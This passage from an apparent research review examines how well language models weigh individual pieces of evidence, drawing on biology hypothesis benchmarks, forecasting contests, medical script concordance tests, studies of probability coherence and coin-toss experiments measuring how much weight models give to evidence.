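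Large updates can also produce little net movement, because many of them cancel out when a model overreacts in both directions. After 16 results, Opus 5 had moved toward the truth by an average of 1.4 decibans, enough to turn 50% into 58%. Qwen3 without reasoning had moved by 4.4 decibans, enough to turn 50% into 73%, but it had the worst Brier score of all.

Part of the apparent overreaction is noise. If a model's answers to the same prompt range from 30% to 35%, some of its "updates" are random variation unrelated to the outcome, which pushes the slope toward zero. This analysis used only one answer per prompt, so the slopes for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol probably exaggerate the overreaction by an unknown amount. Noise cannot explain all of it, because another trained version of Qwen3, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt, had a slope of 0.41.

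The analysis leaves out results that did not change a model's stated probability. For the model with the best slope, 0.89, these made up 68% of the total. The slope shows that this model's updates were about the right size when it made them, but not that it was right to ignore the other results.

### Relevance, order and conflicting results

Specialists in each field ranked the kinds of evidence by how directly they bear on a hypothesis. For the drug hypotheses, they ranked results for the same drug in other cells first, followed by results for drugs that work in a similar way, results for other drugs in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects on all genes, and unrelated experiments. A sensible judge would usually react more to evidence higher on this list.

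The size of the models' updates tracked the relevance of the evidence only loosely. In the trained model that followed the relevance ranking most closely, the rank correlation between relevance and update size was between 0.18 and 0.37, depending on the field. We should not expect even an ideal judge to score near 1, because a highly relevant experiment may have an inconclusive result. The prompt also made the test easier by labeling how each result relates to the hypothesis, including whether it is unrelated, so the models did not have to recognize irrelevance themselves.

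Judged by the specialists' ranking of the drug hypotheses, all the models gave too little weight to drugs that work in a similar way. They may have been partly right. In the belumosudil case, the prompt described the malaria drug artesunate as having the same mechanism because the database lists both drugs as inhibitors, though of different things. In its written reasoning, the trained model described this label as questionable and set the result aside.

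The order of the evidence had small effects. The researchers placed one compelling result at different positions among nine uninformative ones. Opus 5 gave the compelling result 0.27 decibans less weight when it came first, enough to shift a probability near 50% by about 1.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no detectable effect. This agrees with Xiao and Yu's finding that order rarely mattered when models received all the evidence at once, though it mattered greatly when they searched for it.

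In another check, the researchers took a result that supported the hypothesis and created a reversed version that opposed it just as strongly. They gave the models each result alone and then both together. If the weights add, the effect of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate effects. GPT-5.6-Sol came within 0.26 decibans of that sum and Opus 5 within 1.55, while Qwen3 without reasoning was off by 7.54.

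The weights should not necessarily add, though, because these two results are not independent. They report opposite outcomes of the same experiment. A careful scientist who saw both would suspect a mistake and might discount them. Such caution could explain a gap of 1.55 decibans, but a gap of 7.54 is harder to defend.

### What training changed

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3 on EDB-Bio and called them Ibis0. Two write a probability as text, one immediately and one after writing out its reasoning, and were rewarded according to the Brier score. The third is a classifier, which produces a number without writing any text. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a predicted probability and how often hypotheses given that probability were supported.

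| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3, direct answer | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 |
| Ibis0, direct answer | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

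Training almost eliminated the calibration error and improved the rankings, but it did not improve everything. The classifier had the best Brier score and ranking, yet it was also the version with the slope of 0.41, showed the largest order effect of any model, and combined conflicting results less well than either frontier model. A model can therefore give good probabilities on average without weighing each piece of evidence well.

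Written reasoning helped Qwen3 before training but not afterwards, when the version that answered immediately did slightly better. The comparison after training is not quite even, because the reasoning version was trained with fewer attempts per question and its selected checkpoint came from earlier in training. Reasoning also reduced the extra weight the models gave to the result that came first, by about half a deciban both before and after training. In the trained model, this turned a slight preference for earlier results into a slight preference for later ones.

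To see whether the skill carried over to new subjects, the researchers trained classifiers on two of the fields and tested them on the third. These classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination. On the drug and genetic variant hypotheses, they did no better than answering 50% every time. They had learned what range of probabilities to use, but not how to tell which hypotheses in an unfamiliar field were more likely. The researchers acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over only because exactly half the hypotheses in every field are supported. A classifier that learned to center its answers on 50% might be badly calibrated in a field where 10% of hypotheses are true.

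Some of what the models learned may have little to do with biology. A simple program given only the numerical results, without the names of any drugs, genes or cells, scored 0.221 on the drug hypotheses after training, not far behind the Ibis0 classifier's 0.206 and about the same as the two frontier models after the correction to their scale. Memorization seems to have mattered less. The results that decided 53% of the genetic variant test hypotheses also appeared in the training evidence, but leaving out all such hypotheses changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

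The researchers also used Ibis0 to choose the next experiment to look at. Their method simulates the possible results of each experiment and picks the one expected to reduce the classifier's uncertainty most. Its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the first choice of the best model that simply named an experiment. But the same classifier guided the choices and measured the information, which favors the method. The method beat Opus 5 only slightly on a more neutral measure, the probability that the classifier ended up giving to the truth. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it named an experiment without the simulations.

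### The forecasting record

These results seem to conflict with how well AI systems now predict world events. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the same questions about politics, economics and other news. Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 contest and an AI system came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). On August 20, a bot led the summer contest, with people in second and third, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). AI systems finished first and second when that contest ended in September, the first time any had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Each contest has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

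A separate contest in Metaculus' *FutureEval* program compares bots with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Only the best bots working as a team matched the professionals, since four professionals individually finished ahead of every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

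ForecastBench, another ongoing test, has produced similar results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the best systems probably match superforecasters, who are exceptionally accurate human forecasters. But the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, whose current estimates the forecasters can see.

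In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get on the market questions by copying the market estimate. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying would score 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models averaged about 51.5 without the market estimate and 68.1 with it, so even the models given the estimate would have done better on average by repeating it. Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market estimate. After a correction for the number of tests, none of them, including the superforecasters, was significantly better.

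### What a good forecast can hide

Forecasting success shows that a complete system can turn a large body of evidence into accurate probabilities. A system that usually treated weak evidence as strong would have difficulty matching professional forecasters over many questions. But the final score doesn't show how much weight the system gave any one piece of evidence.

One reason is that a forecaster may start from a very good estimate. If the market price implies a probability of 80% and the day's news is unimportant, a system will do well whether it ignores the news or reads it carefully and concludes that nothing has changed. Errors can also cancel. If a system gives twice the proper weight to two reports, one worth 6 decibans in favor of an event and the other 6 decibans against it, the final probability is exactly right.

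A system's design can reduce such errors further. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster that searches the web for up to ten steps. After each step, it writes down a probability and a summary of the evidence for and against, which it reads before continuing. The system repeats this process five times and combines the answers. On 400 past ForecastBench questions from late 2025, the version using Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a Brier Index of 73.3, which was 3.4 points better than using market estimates and historical averages without a language model. The gain was statistically significant on questions about data such as stock prices, but not on prediction-market questions.

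Keeping the written record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts by 3 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2, but did not help GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why, but the record may steady a model's judgment, since both Gemini models' repeated forecasts for market questions varied much less with it.

The record also shows that individual updates can be erratic. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed. In one run, the system's estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after a first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. Further searching turned up the president's order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, and the estimate rose to 65%. That rise amounts to 15 decibans of evidence, which would be appropriate if the new information were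 about 35 times as probable if the website was going to make the change as if it was not. The rise may mostly have corrected an excessive fall.

The system then stayed at 65% for seven more steps, during which it found signs that the website used fixed map images. It took these into account only when it submitted its answer, lowering its forecast to 28%. The website did not make the change, so this forecast was better than the five-run average of 57%. Murphy picked this single example as an illustration, but it shows that a system can reach a reasonable answer through updates that are too large, too small or late.

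A stricter test would treat each change in a forecast as Igoe and colleagues treated each experimental result, and check whether events became more likely by as much as the system's probabilities rose. The contest results do not rule out slopes well below 1. They also do not contradict the results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, because the contest systems can search for evidence and combine many answers, while those two models had to judge specialized data from one prompt.

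### Calculating the update or judging it in words

If models give single pieces of evidence the wrong weight, one remedy might be to have them estimate only the likelihoods, with the forecast then calculated using Bayes' rule. Murphy tried this on 80 of the questions, using the same search results for the calculated forecasts as for the ones the model updated in words.

For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event was going to happen, and in a separate request how typical it would be if it was not. The system added 0.5 to each rating, to avoid dividing by zero, then divided the first by the second to get a likelihood ratio. Ratings of 8 and 4, for example, give 8.5/4.5, or about 1.9, which is worth 2.8 decibans. The system then multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1, because search results often repeat one another and adding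 their full weights would count the same fact several times. The most accurate version used 0.35, which reduces the 2.8 decibans to about 1, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 56%.

| Method | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate only | 63.1 |
| Best version with Bayes' rule | 65.7 |
| Updating in words | 70.4 |

The calculated forecasts were better than the starting estimates but clearly worse than the forecasts made in words. This was true even though Murphy chose the multiplier that worked best on these same questions, which should have made the calculated forecasts look better. In one of the eight versions, the best multiplier was zero, meaning that the system did best when it ignored the evidence. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked even worse, because the ratios were too large and often pointed in the wrong direction.

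Bayes' rule is only as accurate as the likelihoods it is given, so this is not evidence against the rule. How typical a web page seems is a poor estimate of its probability, and a model may be unable to judge how likely a particular text would be if the event did not happen. A model that updates in words can consider the search results together, notice that three articles repeat one announcement, and allow for the repetition without quantifying it.

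## Do models weigh new findings in medical diagnosis as clinicians do?

Doctors have to judge whether each new symptom or test result makes a suspected disease more or less likely, and by how much. Medical educators have tested this skill for decades, so researchers can compare models' judgments with those of students and practicing doctors. The models in these comparisons, mostly from 2024 and 2025, did about as well as students but worse than experienced doctors. However, a newer AI system has beaten doctors at naming the correct disease.

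### How the script concordance test works

Each item in a script concordance test describes a case, proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a new finding. For a diagnosis, the test-taker rates how the finding changes its likelihood, typically from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. The task resembles δ-NLI's, but it also tests whether the test-taker can judge the size of the change and recognize irrelevant information.

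Suppose a woman becomes short of breath the day after a long flight, and her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Her chest X-ray is normal. This result makes a clot somewhat more likely, even though it sounds reassuring. Pneumonia and several other causes of breathlessness usually show up on an X-ray, while a clot often does not.

The correct answers come from a panel of experts who take the same test. The panel's most common rating earns full credit. Any other rating earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common one. If 15 experts rated the X-ray, the credit might look like this:

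| Rating | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| +1 | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| −1 | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under this rule, the 15 experts would average 0.71 on this item, and someone picking a rating at random would average 0.375. A perfect score is therefore not a realistic target, and a model's score means little without doctors' scores on the same items.

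### Models against students and doctors

McCoy and colleagues gave the test to language models in a study that appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They used 750 questions from ten sets of medical exams, nine of them previously unreleased. For comparison, they had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study, gives these scores for five of the ten models:

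| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also reports 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models matched or beat the students on several exams, but they scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

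The models, especially those trained to reason before answering, chose the extreme ratings too often. They also often failed to recognize findings that should not have changed the diagnosis. Igoe and colleagues likewise found that models' updates in biology were too large on average. But "much more likely" (+2) has no fixed meaning. One reader might rate a finding that triples the odds +2 and another might rate it +1, so a model could lose credit for using the labels differently even if its probabilities changed by the right amount. Asking for a probability before and after each finding would distinguish differences in labeling from updates that are the wrong size.

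PcMED Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step may make them less flexible. o1-preview, which reasons before answering, scored lower than GPT-4o, which does not. But o3, another reasoning model, scored highest, so the results don't show that reasoning caused o1-preview's lower score.

*ER-Reason* (2025) uses script concordance questions about emergency patients, but with three emergency physicians instead of a large panel, because the work takes a lot of specialists' time. The traditional scoring rule would be crude with so few experts, because if all three chose different ratings, three of the five possible answers would earn full credit.

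*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included McCoy's public script concordance questions among 30 medical benchmarks and tested 61 models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 ranked highest on the benchmarks with automatically checkable answers. That ranking combines script concordance with medical knowledge, calculation and other skills, so a high rank doesn't show that a model weighs new findings well.

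### What a correct diagnosis shows

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in the journal Science in which Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

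These results are strong evidence that the system can investigate a case and find the disease. They don't contradict the script concordance results, which come from older models and measure a different skill. The hard cases may favor the system somewhat, since a generalist would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. That explanation is weaker for the emergency cases.

A correct final diagnosis does not show that the updates leading to it were sound, because one decisive test can hide earlier mistakes. Suppose that, before a biopsy, the evidence justifies odds of 1 to 4 that a patient has a certain disease, but a system gives too much weight to some reassuring findings and puts the odds at 1 to 20. The biopsy result is 1,000 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. The correct odds become 250 to 1 and the system's become 50 to 1, or probabilities of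 99.6% and 98%. Both lead to the same diagnosis, although before the biopsy the system was too confident that the patient did not have the disease.

MAI-DxO had to choose its own tests, so its success is more informative than a correct answer about a complete case file. A system that had dismissed the disease would probably never have ordered the biopsy. But choosing tests well requires only a rough idea of which diseases are still worth considering. A system could also make up for poor judgment by ordering many tests, so the number and cost of the tests matter too.

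Other models have done better at the end of a case than at the beginning. In April 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues published a study of 21 models in JAMA Network Open. HealthDay (2026) reports that the models failed more than 80% of the time when asked to list the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, but less than 40% of the time when asked to name the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study, the models struggled most when a case had just begun and they had little information. A list can be wrong in more ways than a single answer, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. The models in AbductionBench's interactive medical tasks also did poorly when they had to gather their own evidence.

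### Experts and outcomes as standards

A script concordance test grades how a model weighs a new finding, which a final diagnosis doesn't show. But it measures agreement with a panel of doctors, who can share a mistake. If most of the panel learned that a certain sign points to a blood clot, but later research shows that the sign is just as common in people without one, a model that answers in line with the research will lose credit for a correct answer. Disagreement within the panel is also a problem. If seven experts choose +1 (more likely) and seven choose −1 (less likely), both answers earn full credit, even though at most one can be right.

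Panels are still valuable for the many findings that nobody has studied well enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. But as models improve, it becomes harder to tell whether the model or the panel is wrong when they disagree. Warner and colleagues had a similar problem when they used language models to grade open-ended answers to medical questions, because some newer models could correct poor reference answers.

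Clinicians could also grade a model's written reasoning. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose giving a correct diagnosis a low score for reasoning if the argument for it is invalid or leaves out critical steps. They have not yet tested whether different raters would give similar scores.

An alternative is to check each estimate against what later happened to the patient. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) does this with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom eventually needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated the probability that a patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. It made each later estimate twice, once with its previous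 estimate shown and once without.

Seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose in all eight models Zeng and Zhang tested, all with at most 32 billion parameters. A warning that the previous estimate might be wrong or outdated made Qwen3-8B rely on it slightly less, but its average error went up a little.

The researchers then replaced the previous estimate with their own figures and left the medical evidence unchanged. Raising the figure from 10% to 90% raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26 percentage points. Some change could be reasonable, because whoever made the earlier assessment might have known something missing from the record. But the model's own earlier estimates added almost nothing to the current records, which already summarized the patient's whole stay.

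Qwen3-8B also changed its estimates more in response to signs of worsening than to signs of improvement. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised its estimate by 45 points on average, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. A difference remained after Zeng and Zhang allowed for how far each estimate could rise or fall, though it reversed for slight changes in breathing. Equal changes in a patient's measurements may not be equally strong evidence in both directions, so the correct updates might also differ in size.

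The experiment provides little evidence about the strongest current systems. Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at telling which patients would need a ventilator, with an AUROC of 0.545. Its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The design is more useful than these results because it tests intermediate judgments without assuming that a panel is right.

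### Confidence when information is missing

A good diagnostician should also notice when there is too little evidence to decide. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4o and three smaller models for an answer and a confidence level, with and without warnings that some clinical details might be missing.

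The warnings hardly changed the models' confidence. The researchers interpret this as a failure to recognize uncertainty, but the warnings didn't remove any information from the questions. Without a warning, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time and its average confidence was 80.9%. With the strongest warning, it was right 83.6% of the time and its average confidence was 79.8%. It was therefore fairly well calibrated, and a large drop in confidence would have made it less so. The other models were overconfident with or without warnings. Mistral 7B was about 99% confident on average but right only half the time.

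In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%, but GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama 3 8B.

The facts of the case still point to the correct answer after it is removed from the options, so a careful doctor might want to say "none of these" instead of "insufficient information". The experiment shows that the models often chose the best of the remaining wrong answers, which is the "best of a bad lot" problem van Fraassen warned about. It doesn't show how they respond when a fact about the patient is missing.

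Warner and colleagues provide a better example of missing information. A physician who reviewed medical exam questions for them found one that asks what to do next for a 63-year-old man with chest pain and an irregular pulse. The question refers to an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but doesn't include it. Giving models such questions with and without the recording would show whether their confidence falls when important evidence is missing.

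### Telling "possible" from "probable"

Doctors also use words to show how plausible a diagnosis is. "Possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether models preserve such distinctions by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b summarize 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians and rewrite them for patients.

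When a model's summary still mentioned a condition, it kept the original degree of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In about two cases in five, the model dropped the qualifying words and stated the condition as a fact, which made it seem more likely without any new evidence. Anyone who relied on such a summary would start with the wrong estimate of how likely the condition was, and could reach the wrong conclusion even after weighing every later finding correctly.

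Telling the models to preserve uncertainty helped, particularly in summaries for clinicians, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 46% to 63%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because a program identified the conditions and qualifying words, and two reviewers judged only 82% of a sample of its results correct.

When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five categories 78% of the time. It was best at recognizing that a condition was absent and worst at recognizing "possible", which it had to distinguish from "probable" and "indeterminate". Its overall accuracy suggests that many of the lost qualifications came from how it rewrote the text, not from misunderstanding the words. As in DERELAB, correct labels did not guarantee that the final text would match them. All three models were small or fast, so stronger models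 might do better at both tasks.

### Letting a program do the arithmetic

In *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program that calculates the probabilities, instead of having the model judge each update. Their system, MedMSA, uses Llama 3.3 70B to list possible diseases and estimate how common each is and how often it would cause the patient's symptoms. The program then simulates many imaginary patients, keeps those who match the real one, and counts how many have each disease.

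One case concerns Sean, a teenage athlete with chest pain who feels lightheaded and whose chest makes a clicking or crunching noise. The noise could be a sign of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. An excerpt from one of the programs gives these figures:

| Possible cause | Initial weight | Probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Sports injury | 0.1 | 0.2 |
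| Other | 0.1 | 0.01 |

We can use these weights and probabilities to calculate the effect of the noise alone. Before the noise is considered, pneumothorax has 0.01 of a total weight of 0.2101, or about 5%. Multiplying each diagnosis's weight by the probability of the noise under that diagnosis gives 0.00001, 0.009, 0.02 and 0.001. Pneumothorax now has 0.009 of a total of 0.03001, or 30%, and a sports injury has 67%. The noise is strong evidence of pneumothorax, but a sports injury is still more probable because it was much more common.

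This approach makes every assumption visible. A doctor who thinks the figure for pneumothorax is wrong can change it and run the program again. But the arithmetic can't correct a bad estimate, as Murphy's forecasting experiment also showed, or add a disease that the language model left out. Collins and colleagues generated 20 programs for each of four versions of Sean's case, and between 8 and 15 of each 20 ran successfully. Only four of the ten working programs for the version with the noise listed pneumothorax, so no evidence could have made it the leading diagnosis in the other six.

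A physician on the research team found the results generally sensible, but thought the probability of a heart attack was much too high in two of the four versions. The physician also objected to how much probability went to "other", since a doctor can't tell from that category what to look for. Collins and colleagues present MedMSA as a proof of concept, and four versions of one invented patient's case cannot show whether it diagnoses more accurately than a language model alone.

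## Do a model's separate answers agree on how plausible a conclusion is?

A model can label a piece of evidence correctly and then give a verdict that doesn't fit the label, as GPT-5-mini did in DERELAB. If a model has a single judgment of how plausible a conclusion is, it should give consistent answers however it is asked, and it should act on that judgment. For example, a model that gives a 17% chance that a glass broke should give an 83% chance that it did not, and should refuse an even-money bet that it broke. If its answers conflict, its score on one kind of question may not predict how it will use the same evidence elsewhere, though answers that agree can still be wrong.

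### Predicting one answer from the others

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could account for a model's answers to many questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three about how likely the event was and 13 that required a decision.

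Most of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Another made missing a real case twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. To get the best average result, a model should act in all three cases whenever it estimates that the probability is above one third.

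The researchers inferred a degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for making these predictions as all the other answers together. This supports the common practice of asking a strong model for a probability.

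Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended on how the researchers described the problem. They often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt called the action a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have something like a degree of belief, but do not consistently convert it into probabilities and decisions.

These rankings are a fairly easy test. If some patients are obviously at high risk and others obviously are not, a model's answers can rank most pairs the same way even if they conflict on the borderline cases. The answers can also put patients in the same order but give them different numbers.

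### Do the probabilities add up?

Probability theory sets a stricter standard, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, and will buy bets at those prices. We could sell it one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. We would collect $1.10, pay out $1, and make 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book.

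Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for forecasts about stock returns and measured the forecasts' incoherence by the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. They found substantial incoherence, which was greater when the events had richer logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details could increase it tenfold.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that seven models usually passed the simplest checks. For every model, probabilities that should have added up to 1 had a sum within 0.02 of 1 at least half the time. Potash then used a harder check, the law of total probability, which says that the probability of a conclusion must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is.

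In one problem, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from past reports whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall probability that the plant will close is therefore:

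0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the probability implied by its other answers. A model could pass this test with wrong probabilities as long as they were consistent with each other.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. In log-odds, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was more than four times GPT-6.1 Sol's. Models did very well when the problem was a plain calculation with all the numbers given. They did worst when the conclusion combined several linked claims and the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually".

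Some of the gaps were noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large average gaps, but when Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero, while Gemini's tended to stay on the same side of zero. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini. The models had no common bias, since Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied and Gemini's tended to be lower.

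When a model's direct answer differed greatly from the probability implied by its other answers, the direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as when the two almost matched. This is partly inevitable, because two different estimates of the same probability can't both be right. Comparing them is still useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. The implied probability was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time.

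### Equal estimates, unequal evidence

Two estimates can agree now and still respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Suppose we start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and 20 heads in 40 tosses give 21/42, so both estimates are 0.50. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or 0.51. The second estimate moves less because it is based on more evidence.

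Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much evidence a model's estimate is worth. They showed the model a set of tosses, either listed one by one or summarized as totals, then added 16 new tosses and compared the influence of the old and new evidence:

worth of the old evidence = number of new tosses × (effect of the old tosses ÷ effect of the new tosses)

For example, suppose that changing the old tosses from 25% heads to 75% heads raises the final estimate by 30 points, while making the same change to the 16 new tosses raises it by 15. The old evidence has twice the influence of the new, so it is worth 32 tosses. If there were really 64 old tosses, they should have had four times the influence. (Li and colleagues call this quantity the weight of a belief. It is a number of observations, unlike Good's weight of evidence, which is a logarithm.)

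They tested nine open models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, and asked for the estimate in two ways. One question was how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the other was the probability of heads on the next toss. The form of the question and the form of the evidence should make no difference. The table shows what 64 tosses were worth in some of the larger models:

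| Model | Next 100 tosses: listed | Next 100 tosses: summarized | Next toss: listed | Next toss: summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Depending on the model, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when they were listed and as 9 to 151 when they were summarized. The largest of the nine models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

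A high figure can be an average over many answers that ignore the new evidence and some that use it, so it does not necessarily mean that a model cautiously gives the old evidence too much weight. Qwen3-235B's figure of 100 is such an average. After the model had read a summary and then 16 new tosses, 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses repeated the old proportion.

In these tests, the models answered without reasoning first. When three of them were allowed to reason, they usually wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and calculated the answer. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Counting a long list was the hardest step. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%.

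Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol weighted 64 listed tosses as if they were 67 or 72, depending on the question, but weighted 64 summarized tosses as if they were only 49 or 39. Gemini 4 Argon weighted them as 58 to 64 in either form, almost always without separate reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, weighted them as about 66 every time. So not every current model makes errors as large as those of the open models.

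### Does a model keep track of its evidence?

Li and colleagues propose that the open models work out how much evidence supports an estimate each time from the text, rather than storing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, they prevented everything after a list of 64 tosses from drawing on the first 48. The list's influence on the model's prediction of the next toss fell to about a third, as did the number of tosses it counted as. The model had already processed the hidden tosses, but apparently still needed access to them.

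Researchers also tried to give models a belief that no text supported. They used steering, which adds a pattern to a network's internal activity. Here the pattern was the average difference between the network's activity after lists of coin tosses with many heads and after lists with few. Steering made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B predict the next toss as if they had read a different list. But after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the added effect remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, while over 40% of the effect of a real list of 16 tosses remained. An irrelevant passage of the same length, about a library, did not remove the added effect.

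Qwen3.8-27B is an exception. It retained 34% to 61% of the added effect after the new tosses, more than the 29% it retained from a real list. The researchers note that most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of accessing the earlier text directly, but they cannot show that this is the reason.

A model that can always reread the evidence may not need to remember how much there was. But when software shortens a long conversation to a summary, the summary can leave the current estimate unchanged and still make the model respond too strongly or too weakly to new evidence. Coin tosses are also unusually easy to count. Writing out three news reports and a rumor does not produce a total that determines the answer.

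### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

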